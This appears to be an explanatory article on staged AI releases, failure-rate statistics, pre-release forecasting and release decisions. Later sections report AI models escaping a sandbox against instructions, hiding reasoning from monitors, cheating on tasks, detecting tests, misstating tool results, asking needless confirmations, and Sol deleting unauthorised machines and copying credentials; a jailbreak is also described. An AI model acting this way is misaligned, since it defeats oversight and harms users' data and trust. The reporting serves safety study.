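# Releasing AI systems in stages with known flaws and planned upgrades

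## What a staged release is, and what counts as a known flaw

A staged release makes an artificial intelligence (AI) system available in steps, with a decision before each step. The steps can differ in which version of the system people get, who gets it, or what it may do. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have released models this way since 2019. Makers of medical devices and driverless cars face much the same choice, as do governments that put AI into public services. Organizations often release a system with known flaws, which are failures or weaknesses they identified before release and have not removed. They stage the release in the hope that limited access will keep the damage small until a fix arrives, and that early use will reveal problems nobody had seen.

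### The three forms

*Staged release* (Zach Stein-Perlman, 2024), a short post on what AI companies ought to do, lists three ways to stage a release. A developer can release a weaker version before the full system, give the full system to a small number of users first, or give people access with some functions switched off, such as fine-tuning (further training of the model on a customer's own data) or plugins that connect the model to other software.

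Actual launches mix the three. In June 2026 Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against some cybersecurity work, while trusted organisations kept access to Claude Mythos, the version without safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. That launch divided access by both user and function. In November 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security holes. A few vetted customers of one access programme got the new model, the programme's other approved customers were to follow within weeks, and all of them got the older GPT-5.6 Cyber the same day, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

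The work done between stages is as important to a staged release as the stages themselves. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed staged release second on a scale of six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Solaiman described the time between stages as a chance to lower risk, such as by watching for malicious users and studying possible harms. Widening access on a schedule without doing this work only slows the launch. Solaiman found no standard interval between stages, but thought that serious research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. The plan can also fail if the model leaks. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the model itself, and the model leaked after 12 days.

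### GPT-2, and how the term loosened

The practice got its name from OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but released only a much smaller one. It withheld the larger versions because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Versions with more parameters generally wrote more coherent text.

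| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What came out with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement of the full model |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report, and a template contract for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

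Because larger versions were more capable, OpenAI could use what it learned from a small version to decide about releasing a larger one. Staff watched online forums for signs of misuse, and four research institutions studied the model under agreements with the company. In August, OpenAI planned to publish the largest version within a few months. It said a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan, but it did not quantify either condition.

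OpenAI had limited evidence to support the last step, releasing the largest version of GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. The final increase was small, which made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest version. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Other groups had released larger models by then, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a complete example of a staged release.

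At each of those stages, OpenAI put a file on the internet that it could not take back. But in June 2020, it began to offer its models through an application programming interface (API), an online service that lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's own machines. A developer who runs the model can track users, limit their use and, as Solaiman pointed out, revoke their access. A stage then came to mean a level of access that the developer could later reduce, and the definition no longer depended on the model's size. The report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) already treats staged release mainly as a matter of who gets early access. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets it, so that auditors need not fear losing access over an unflattering result.

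By 2024 Stein-Perlman thought "staged release" had no precise meaning for models behind an API, beyond starting narrowly and using that period to notice and fix problems. This looser sense is still in use. The Center for AI Safety reported that OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models with a small group of partners in June 2026 at the US government's request. In September Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public and began with a limited release, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

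### Was the caution over GPT-2 a mistake?

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as good as people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in one jump. On that view, developers could prepare only by practicing on today's weak systems, treating them as if they were dangerous. OpenAI said this was why it had handled GPT-2 as it did. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, with developers learning from the current one how to make the next one safe. It called the resulting policy iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems, seeing how people use and misuse them, and letting society adjust along the way.

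Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes OpenAI's passage about GPT-2 with the phrase "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power", while OpenAI's page now has "outsized caution". Both phrases mean that the company had been more careful than the model warranted.

Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 report and later OpenAI's head of policy research, had left the company by then and objected publicly. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) collected his replies. He wrote that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said none of the caution had rested on a belief that AGI would come suddenly. He was more worried that the new account seemed to set up a burden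 of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and a company keeps releasing systems unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of the history. The stated fears were fake news and spam, which do not depend on a theory of AGI, and learning from a smaller model before releasing a larger one is a small-scale form of iterative deployment. The documents cannot establish what people at OpenAI privately believed, and OpenAI's account has some support from its February announcement, which withheld the full model outright. But nobody knew in early 2019 what the full model would do, so the absence of misuse afterwards does not show that the caution was excessive. Mowshowitz argued this too, and said the purpose of going step by step was to find out while the developer could still stop. He goes too far in suggesting that OpenAI could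 have turned GPT-2 off, since it could hold back only the sizes it had not yet published. He supports iterative deployment if the developer uses it in part to learn when to stop.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan about a more practical problem. Iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from their predecessors. OpenAI's post did allow for this. For models whose risks outweigh their benefits, it mentioned constrained settings and trusted users, which amounts to staged release. So the two sides were closer on method than their quarrel suggests, but they disagreed about how much evidence of danger should be enough to hold a system back.

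### Use inside the company

Stein-Perlman used "release" to mean giving outsiders access, and "deployment" to include a developer's own use as well. The distinction matters because developers now use their most capable models internally well before outsiders get access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how internal use can go wrong. Staff had limited, monitored access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, they told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and it followed those instructions instead. It spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment that should have blocked outside access, and then posted the work publicly.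 OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already copied the technique.

That model affected people outside the company even though it had not been released. In November 2026, Axios quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*. Later that month, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models and announced a 14-day wait before using newly trained ones to research their successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for stronger risk assessment rules that cover models in internal use. Delaying a release therefore reduces exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which a flaw could do harm, but does not eliminate it.

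### Four kinds of known flaw, and the unknown ones

The simplest kind of flaw is that the system is unreliable at its task. Fable 5 had the highest score of any model on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from realistic freelance projects, but it completed only 16.1% of them to a professional standard.

A system can also do its task well but go beyond what its user asked. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization", as the company put it in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

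Another kind of flaw is a safeguard that people can defeat. Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government barred non-citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) that let the model search for security holes. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. It called the jailbreak narrow and restored the model on 1 July with a system that, it said, detects and blocks such attempts with high accuracy. Since high accuracy is not perfect, the restored model presumably still had some weakness of this kind, which was by then a known flaw.

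The last kind of flaw is that the developer cannot fully see what the system is doing. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported that some internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI had concealed how they reached their answers or produced misleading explanations that would satisfy human monitors. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. It judged that OpenAI currently seemed to be detecting misbehaviour, but worried that later models would hide it better.

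This last flaw makes the other three harder to measure. It is also only partly known, because a developer may know that it has a blind spot without knowing what is in it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release. OpenAI's long-running model is a plainer case, since the existing tests had not covered what it did. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and restored limited use under closer monitoring.

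Releasing a system in stages limits how many people a known flaw can reach. It also helps developers find unknown flaws, but a narrow stage can miss some of them because a few hundred selected users will not try everything that millions would.

### When staging adds little

Stein-Perlman doubted that staged release mattered much in 2024. He argued that few releases moved the frontier far, and that a small advance hardly needs to be introduced gradually. He also listed what a careful developer would do anyway: run tests that bring out any dangerous abilities, leave a margin in case those tests missed something, make its safeguards hard to break, and monitor what users send to the model. If all of that works, the developer has little left to learn from a narrow first stage, so staging is unnecessary.

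He argued that staging matters more when developers are bad at assessing risk before release and at preventing misuse afterwards, and his impression was that no company yet did everything well. He thought it would matter even more once fairly small gains in ability could enable catastrophic misuse. He tentatively suggested that developers then release frontier models at first without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps), or give fuller access only to trusted users or to a group small enough to watch closely. His argument covered outsiders misusing models that stay on the developer's servers. One reader replied that publishing a model's weights at once rules staging out, which made open release the other point of disagreement.

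The condition now looks largely satisfied, at least for cybersecurity. Fable 5's safeguards failed within days of release. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. Jumps between models have also grown. Fable 5 scored about twice as high as the next-best model on the Remote Labor Index. These larger jumps undercut Stein-Perlman's first premise. They also bear on Trager's objection, because the more a new system differs from the last one, the less its developer can learn from the last one's users. The original argument still seems right for an ordinary update to a well-tested model, provided the developer's tests are as good as the developer believes.

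## Measuring a flaw before release

Before a developer can decide whether a flaw is tolerable, it needs to estimate how often the flaw will occur once people are using the system. The obvious method is to run the system many times and calculate the fraction of runs that fail. This works for common flaws, such as failing one task in five. Rare failures are much harder to estimate, because a developer may test a few thousand conversations and then serve 100 million a day.

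### What a clean test rules out

Suppose n test conversations produce no failures. Let p be the true failure rate, meaning the chance that any one conversation goes wrong. If the conversations are independent of each other, the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large this chance is tiny, so a clean result is evidence against a large p. Statisticians usually draw the line at the failure rate that would give a clean result only 5% of the time, and call it the 95% upper limit:

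(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p. The limit is therefore

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of 10,000 conversations finds no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that is 30,000 failures a day. The real figure may be far lower, but the developer cannot tell from this test. The developer would need 300 million test conversations without a failure to lower that limit to one failure a day, which is three days of the system's traffic.

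In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. With 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, this would take about 12.5 years. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

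One death during the test miles would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles by the same method. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

These figures only show that a rate is below some ceiling. Estimating the rate takes more evidence, because the developer has to see the failure happen many times, which takes longer the rarer the failure is. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 failures. Measuring a death rate equal to that of human drivers would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Measuring a chatbot flaw that shows up in one conversation in 10,000 would take about 960,000 test conversations.

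Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars before people started using them. This supports staged release, since some of the evidence can only come from use. But the same arithmetic applies to each stage. If 1,000 early users have ten conversations each and nothing goes wrong, the developer has another 10,000 trials but can again rule out only failure rates above 0.03%.

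### Where the bound breaks

The bound holds only if every test is an independent draw from the conditions of real use. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor agreed with Phil Koopman, a specialist in driverless cars, that assumptions like this are normally wrong. The contributor still thought the calculation was worth doing, because a safety claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic, and developers still make such claims on far too little evidence. The contributor also thought Kalra and Paddock were wrong to treat a car as if its mileage were all anyone knew about it. Its makers have taken precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the failure-free miles add to the confidence they already had. That seems right, though the answer then depends heavily on how well founded the earlier confidence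 was.

Test conversations are often not independent. If a developer writes 100 prompts and runs each one 100 times, the resulting 10,000 conversations cover only 100 situations. If failures depend mainly on the situation, the effective sample size is closer to 100, and the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

Running each prompt only once has a different weakness, because language models choose their words partly at random and may refuse a request once but comply the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When they generated one answer per request by always picking the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least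 one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the safest model, the rate rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A user who gets a refusal can ask again, so a test with one answer per request is a poor guide to what a persistent user will get.

Attackers make this much worse because the bound concerns the average over ordinary use, while an attacker looks for the rare input that fails and can then repeat or publish it. After that, the failure rate depends mostly on how many people copy the attack. The jailbreak that Amazon reportedly found in Fable 5 was this kind of problem. Any number of ordinary conversations without a failure would have been little evidence that no such jailbreak existed.

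Users may also word their requests differently from the tests. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a developer that tests one phrasing may learn little about the others. Graders can also miss failures, since a conversation counts as "clean" whenever the grader, usually another AI model, finds nothing wrong. If the grader misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

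### Forecasting from the nearest misses

The zero-failure bound treats all clean tests alike. But a prompt that gets a harmful answer once in 100 tries is more worrying than one that gets it once in a billion, even if the model refused both in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, used this difference to predict failures that had not yet happened. Their method has five steps.

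1. Collect a few hundred or a thousand test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. For each query, estimate its "elicitation probability", the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The direct way is to sample many answers and count.
3. Convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out what share of queries score higher, and plot the logarithm of that share against the score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect the points to lie close to a straight line, so fit one.
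5. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use. Read off the score there and convert it back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst query among n.

In an invented example of the extrapolation, one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.012%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1.1%. These probabilities have scores of about −2.2 and −1.5, so each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.7 to the score. Two more tenfold increases give the worst query in 100,000 a score of −0.1, which converts to a probability of 33%. A developer who has seen no query work more than about 1% of the time should therefore expect that, among 100,000 queries from users, one will work about a third of the time.

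The same line also helps estimate the chance that at least one of the n answers is a failure. That chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the elicitation probability of one query. It can be high even when every p is low.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to elicit instructions for making it. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries as the test set and another 10,000 to 90,000 as the deployment, then compared the forecast with the results from the larger set. Across all settings, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, the figure was 86%. Forecasts that are too low are the more serious error for safety. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler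 method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, the difference between 3,000 failures a day and 30,000. Most of the experiments also measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence or keyword, which the researchers could calculate with little compute, rather than the chance that it would give any useful instructions. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted, 75% of the time, whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

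Sampling hundreds of answers to every query takes a lot of compute, and Angell and colleagues offer a method that needs fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate. In their tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The developer needs access to the model's internals and has to induce many failures on purpose. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, warn that inducing failures may itself be dangerous if they are severe.

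The bigger problem with extrapolation is that the line reflects only the kinds of query in the test set. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the Jones method on real user prompts that WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, marks as toxic. They forecast the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They attribute this to rare kinds of risky prompt that are common enough to turn up in use but too rare to appear in a small test set, so the line doesn't account for them.

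This fits with Jones and colleagues' better results. One model following one instruction wrote all their queries for each substance, so the small and large sets probably contained similar queries. Real users are more varied. Jones and colleagues said that they had not studied changes in use or attackers who adapt to the model, and that their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets. A deployment with 100 million conversations would be 100,000 times larger than a test set of 1,000 queries. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60, but no developer has yet reported using it on a commercial model.

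### Replaying real conversations

Another way to deal with unrepresentative test queries is to use queries from real users. In June 2026, OpenAI announced a method called Deployment Simulation in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full.

The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with its current model, removes identifying details and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The candidate model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the developer adds any that matter to its list. A grading model with fixed instructions measures how often each kind on the list occurs, and the developer uses that rate as its forecast. After release, the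 same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the new rate with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI made its forecasts by replaying conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, about 200,000 from each. It used the remaining 700,000 or so, which were with GPT-5.4, to check its forecasts for that model. The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about the results of a web search.

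The check was stricter than most, though less rigorous than OpenAI implied by calling it "pre-registered" in its announcement. The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts in March 2026, before release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts were not significantly better than either of the two simpler methods the team compared them with. The April forecasts were clearly better than one of those methods, a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used in its system cards. That advantage became borderline when the team corrected errors it had found after seeing the results, so Williams and colleagues do not count it as confirmed.

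The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases across three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. However, only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, and the team analysed the others in retrospect. Three of the misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremist content, where OpenAI had seen no failures on those prompts with either the old or the new model and so could not predict a change. Including small changes narrows the gap to 20 correct out of 27 for the simulation and 16 for the difficult prompts.

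The other comparison was with the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better on average. Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which made the no-change forecast hard to beat. The simulation was closer on eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but a developer does not know in advance which kinds will change that much.

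Four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how uneven the results were. The figures are failures per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting facts as true despite reasoning that they are not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
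| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast would have been very useful because it predicted the tripling of a common form of dishonesty almost exactly. The last was too low by a factor of 21 and had the direction of change wrong. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its forecasts, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. That is accurate enough for most decisions if the developer can tell which forecasts are bad.

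Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to the simulation's software. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, the results should have matched the real rates but often did not. They calculated that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause, a difference between the systems that generated the simulated and the real replies. If they are right, later forecasts should be noticeably better, and OpenAI can show this by publishing the forecasts alongside the outcomes.

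Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real or as tests, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from OpenAI's conventional tests. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would therefore distort the results of conventional tests far more than those of simulated conversations.

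### What a replay cannot find

OpenAI says the simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, behaviour just below that rate would still occur almost 500 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Missing a flaw hardly matters if it causes mild annoyance, but it matters a great deal if the flaw could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI therefore presents the simulation as an addition to adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures.

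The method is also weak on uses that don't appear in conversations with the previous model, such as the new things people try when a model becomes more capable or gains new tools. The sample left out business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. Each simulation covers only one reply, although the team found little benefit from simulating several in early experiments. Some of the grading depends on the model's written reasoning, so the counts would become unreliable if models learned to hide their intentions there.

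OpenAI cites the calculator trick, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, as evidence that the audit can find new flaws. According to a later analysis, the audit would have caught the trick before release. This is one success, involving a fairly common behaviour in a model whose flaw the team already knew about.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data. They correctly predicted whether one model would misbehave more than another 63.9% of the time. An independent auditor could therefore roughly check a developer's claims without its private data, at least for ordinary chat.

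Agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by using other software, are the hardest to test before release. A single task may involve hundreds of actions, and letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has a second model imitate the software's responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and records of past responses. To check how realistic the simulations were, OpenAI asked another model to pick out the real run from a pair. That model chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time, close to guessing, when it had all of them. OpenAI has since relied on the method for a major launch, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

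Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, uses a simpler kind of simulation to test its customer service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a paper by its researchers, describes running batches of 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, with fake responses from any software that could change a customer's account. The tests caught agents failing to use their tools properly and a server set up without the component that reads their tool requests. They did not cover delays, lasting changes to accounts or the behaviour of the bank's own systems. A batch of 100 with no failures also rules out only failure rates above about 3%, so Nubank still evaluates agents live with customers before it decides on wider use.

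Simulations like these cover the tasks people already give agents, so they can miss failures that appear only with new kinds of work, such as the sandbox escape by OpenAI's long-running model.

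## Deciding which flaws are acceptable

Deciding whether to release a model requires judging how much failure is acceptable, as well as measuring how often it fails. Developers and regulators use at least six tests to make that judgment, and a model can pass one and fail another. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with flaws it had described publicly, then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over flaws that sound much like Sol's. It is not obvious which test, if any, the company applied.

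### A fixed limit

One approach is to set the same limit for every model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its models' most dangerous capabilities, sets such a limit for "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model has "High" capability in one of these areas if it significantly increases an existing risk, and "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". A Critical model also needs them during development.

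OpenAI applied this test to the GPT-5.6 models. It treated all three as High for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, and concluded that its safeguards were sufficient.

The main weakness is the word "sufficiently", because OpenAI doesn't say how low the probability of severe harm must be. It lists evidence that could support a decision, such as how much effort testers need to find a jailbreak and how quickly staff fix one, but describes the list as illustrative. Two people could agree on all the test results and still disagree about whether the model passes. The limit also ignores smaller harms, so a model that often lies about its work can pass if the lies are unlikely to contribute to severe harm.

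### Comparisons with other models

A developer can instead ask whether a new model is better than the one it replaces. OpenAI's framework doesn't require this comparison, but the company made it when launching Astra and reported that "GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". (An aligned model acts as its developers and users intend.) The comparison is appealing because people who switch to the better model should experience fewer failures, and developers can test for improvement by giving both models the same tasks.

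But the previous version may have been bad, so being better than it doesn't show that a new version's flaws are acceptable. Use can also grow faster than the failure rate falls. If a new model fails half as often but people give it three times as much work, the number of failures rises by 50%.

The test of marginal risk compares a model with everything else people can already use. OpenAI tracks only dangers that are "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm with existing tools. Anthropic used a similar argument in June 2026 about the jailbreak that Amazon had found in Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same security holes. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the one demonstration attack that Fable 5 had produced. Anthropic still blocked the technique, but concluded that it had exposed no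 capability unique to Fable 5.

This test can miss cumulative risk because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every new model makes attackers 5% more effective than existing tools do, and each developer dismisses 5% as negligible. After 15 releases, attackers are about twice as effective. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons avoids this by comparing the model's help with the tools available in 2021, though this fixed baseline will look increasingly artificial as time passes.

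### Weighing costs against benefits

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their staff "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers speak of reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal said that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would remove.

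OpenAI's monitoring of Astra shows how the British test would apply, though OpenAI does not claim to follow it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the monitoring's compute overhead at about 20%. Under the test, OpenAI would have to accept this overhead unless it greatly outweighed the harm that monitoring prevents. But a developer knows the overhead far more precisely than the harm, so it can easily convince itself that a precaution isn't worthwhile. The test can also leave a very large risk in place if every remedy is extremely expensive. Britain's safety regulator therefore sets a limit, generally treating a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it.

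Another test is whether a product's benefits exceed its harms. Under the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration, a medical device is safe if its "probable benefits to health" in its intended use "outweigh any probable risks". OpenAI made a similar argument for Sol in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It expected "substantial benefit for legitimate defensive work" because Sol was better at finding and fixing security holes than at carrying out complete attacks.

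Even when the total benefits of a release outweigh its harms, the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit. Organisations that use Sol to secure their software gain from its release, but Sol may delete someone else's files. The developer also profits from the release and usually supplies the estimate of the release's benefits.

The European Union's AI Act leaves the most room for judgment. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, to reduce risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Suppose a provider finds that, even after retraining, its tool rejects qualified people with career breaks slightly more often than other qualified people. Article 9 does not specify how large that gap may be, so one provider could accept a result that another would reject. But providers must set their thresholds before testing,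 which makes it harder to choose a convenient one after seeing the results.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

All of these tests leave room for judgement, so it matters who decides. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and it can reject the group's advice or decide without the group.

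A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision and demand reports, but only the board itself may reverse it. Outside experts may give opinions or test the model, but they have no vote. Governments can still intervene under their own powers, as the US government did with Fable 5. Under the EU's Article 9, the provider also makes the first judgement about acceptable risk.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI knew before Sol's general release that the model overstepped its instructions more often than GPT-5.5. It disclosed this in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, when access was limited to a small group of partners at the US government's request, and repeated the details in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July.

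The evidence came from a simulation like those in the previous section, using coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use by its staff. It found no level 4 cases, in which the action would be part of a broader plan.

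In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. In another case, it searched for hidden login credentials and copied them to a different machine to keep a job running.

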